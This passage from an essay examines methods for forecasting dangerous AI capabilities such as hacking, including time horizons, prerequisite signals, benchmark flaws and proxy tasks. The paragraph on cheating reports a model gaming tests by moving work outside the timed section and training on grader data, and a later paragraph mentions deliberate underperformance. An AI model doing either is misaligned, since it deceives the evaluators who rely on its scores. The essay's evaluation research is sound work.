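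Forecasters have struggled with this measure too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative.

A time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The trend in time horizons also may not extend to work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports.

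### When a dangerous skill departs from general ability

Any forecast from general scores assumes that the dangerous skill will keep pace with the others, but developers can hold that skill back. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new model would score 90%. Removing material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data lowers its score to 80%.

If the removal left the model's other skills unchanged, a forecast based on those skills would be ten points too high and would raise a false alarm at an alert threshold of 85%. The forecast would still be right that hacking had improved a lot, because the removal would undo only about 27% of the gain over the previous model, measured in log-odds.

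The opposite case would be more dangerous. A developer who trained a model specifically for attacks could improve its hacking without raising its scores in other fields, and a forecast based on general ability would then come too late.

Progress can also be uneven without anyone intending it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. A faster general trend may therefore be a poor guide to progress in a dangerous skill that is hard to check automatically.

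### When the prerequisites appear but the capability doesn't

A method that treats prerequisites as a warning will raise false alarms if models acquire them for other reasons. Howe tested this on very small language models, using induction as the capability. Induction here means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It is harmless, but it suits the test because researchers know one of its prerequisites, a component that looks back at the previous token.

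In 30 training runs, the time this component formed predicted when induction would emerge, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on how well the model predicted text had an equally high correlation, but a median lead of only 50 steps. That rule was practically detecting induction as it happened, so a high correlation alone doesn't show early warning.

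Howe then designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose. In each of ten runs where induction could not develop, the component still formed and raised a false alarm. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required the first signs of induction in the model's behavior, and the median lead in successful runs was 1,900 steps.

A table of AI models could have the same problem. Skill at writing software may be a prerequisite for hacking, but models acquire it because programmers want it. If models Q and R both write good code but only Q later completes attacks, a warning based on coding skill would have been a false alarm for R.

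Economic complexity methods also have less information than Howe did, because they use only test results, and Howe's best single predictor came from inside the model. In the first experiment, the gradual improvement in behavior before induction emerged was almost useless for predicting when it would emerge (the correlation was −0.03).

### Rare successes that mislead

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* provides a real model-by-task matrix for hacking, covering eight older models and 40 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first overall and Claude 3 Opus fourth. But on a cryptography task called Missing Bits, Claude 3 Opus completed two thirds of the subtasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed half. With a pass mark of 60%, only Claude 3 Opus of the two would pass this task. The table doesn't show whether that result reflects an unusual skill or chance.

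Some surprising results come from problems with the tests. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a flaw and has to use it to make a program crash. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and that the instructions didn't make clear that the model had to use that particular flaw. A model could therefore crash the program in another way without solving the intended problem. Failures can also be misleading, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that the required attack is possible for only 60% to 70% of its flaws.

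A model can also cheat. When one of Anthropic's tests required Mythos Preview to speed up a program, it moved the work outside the part that the test timed. In another test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic checked the transcripts and excluded these results. Without such checks, the results could have looked like exceptional abilities, which the fitness-complexity algorithm would have rewarded.

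Scores can also understate what a model can do if testers prompt it poorly or if it underperforms on purpose. Calculations that use only the table of scores can't correct this. A rare success is best treated as a reason to repeat the test and read what the model did, not as a warning.

### Tasks that no model has passed

A method needs information about a task from outside the table to warn about the first model that can do it. ADeLe-style ratings provide this because they don't depend on any model's results. Suppose a dangerous task is rated 5 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge, and the best model is at 4.2 on both scales. The model would have enough knowledge but not enough reasoning, and developers could watch how quickly the gap in reasoning closes.

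This requires someone to describe the dangerous task first, so it still needs a list of dangerous tasks. ADeLe's first version also has no questions rated above 5 and no tasks that require tools, and an attack on a network would require them.

Some dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, should never be run in full, so researchers have to use safer substitutes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that success on these doesn't reliably predict success on the real task. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are, partly from their descriptions, and trusting a substitute only if its results predict those on other tasks within a certain range of similarity. This resembles the trade study in which product descriptions predicted new exports better than export patterns did. However, the suggested standard only requires a substitute to explain more than 25% of the variation in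 results that weren't used to make the prediction, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

Relatedness would be easier to test on hacking, because Epoch AI publishes the results behind its cyber index. Using only the results available on a given date, a researcher could calculate which models were closest to each benchmark they had not yet mastered, then check which models mastered it next. The forecasts would have to beat both the general index and a direct test with partial credit. Epoch's data include only a few dozen cyber benchmarks, which is enough to detect a large advantage but too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.
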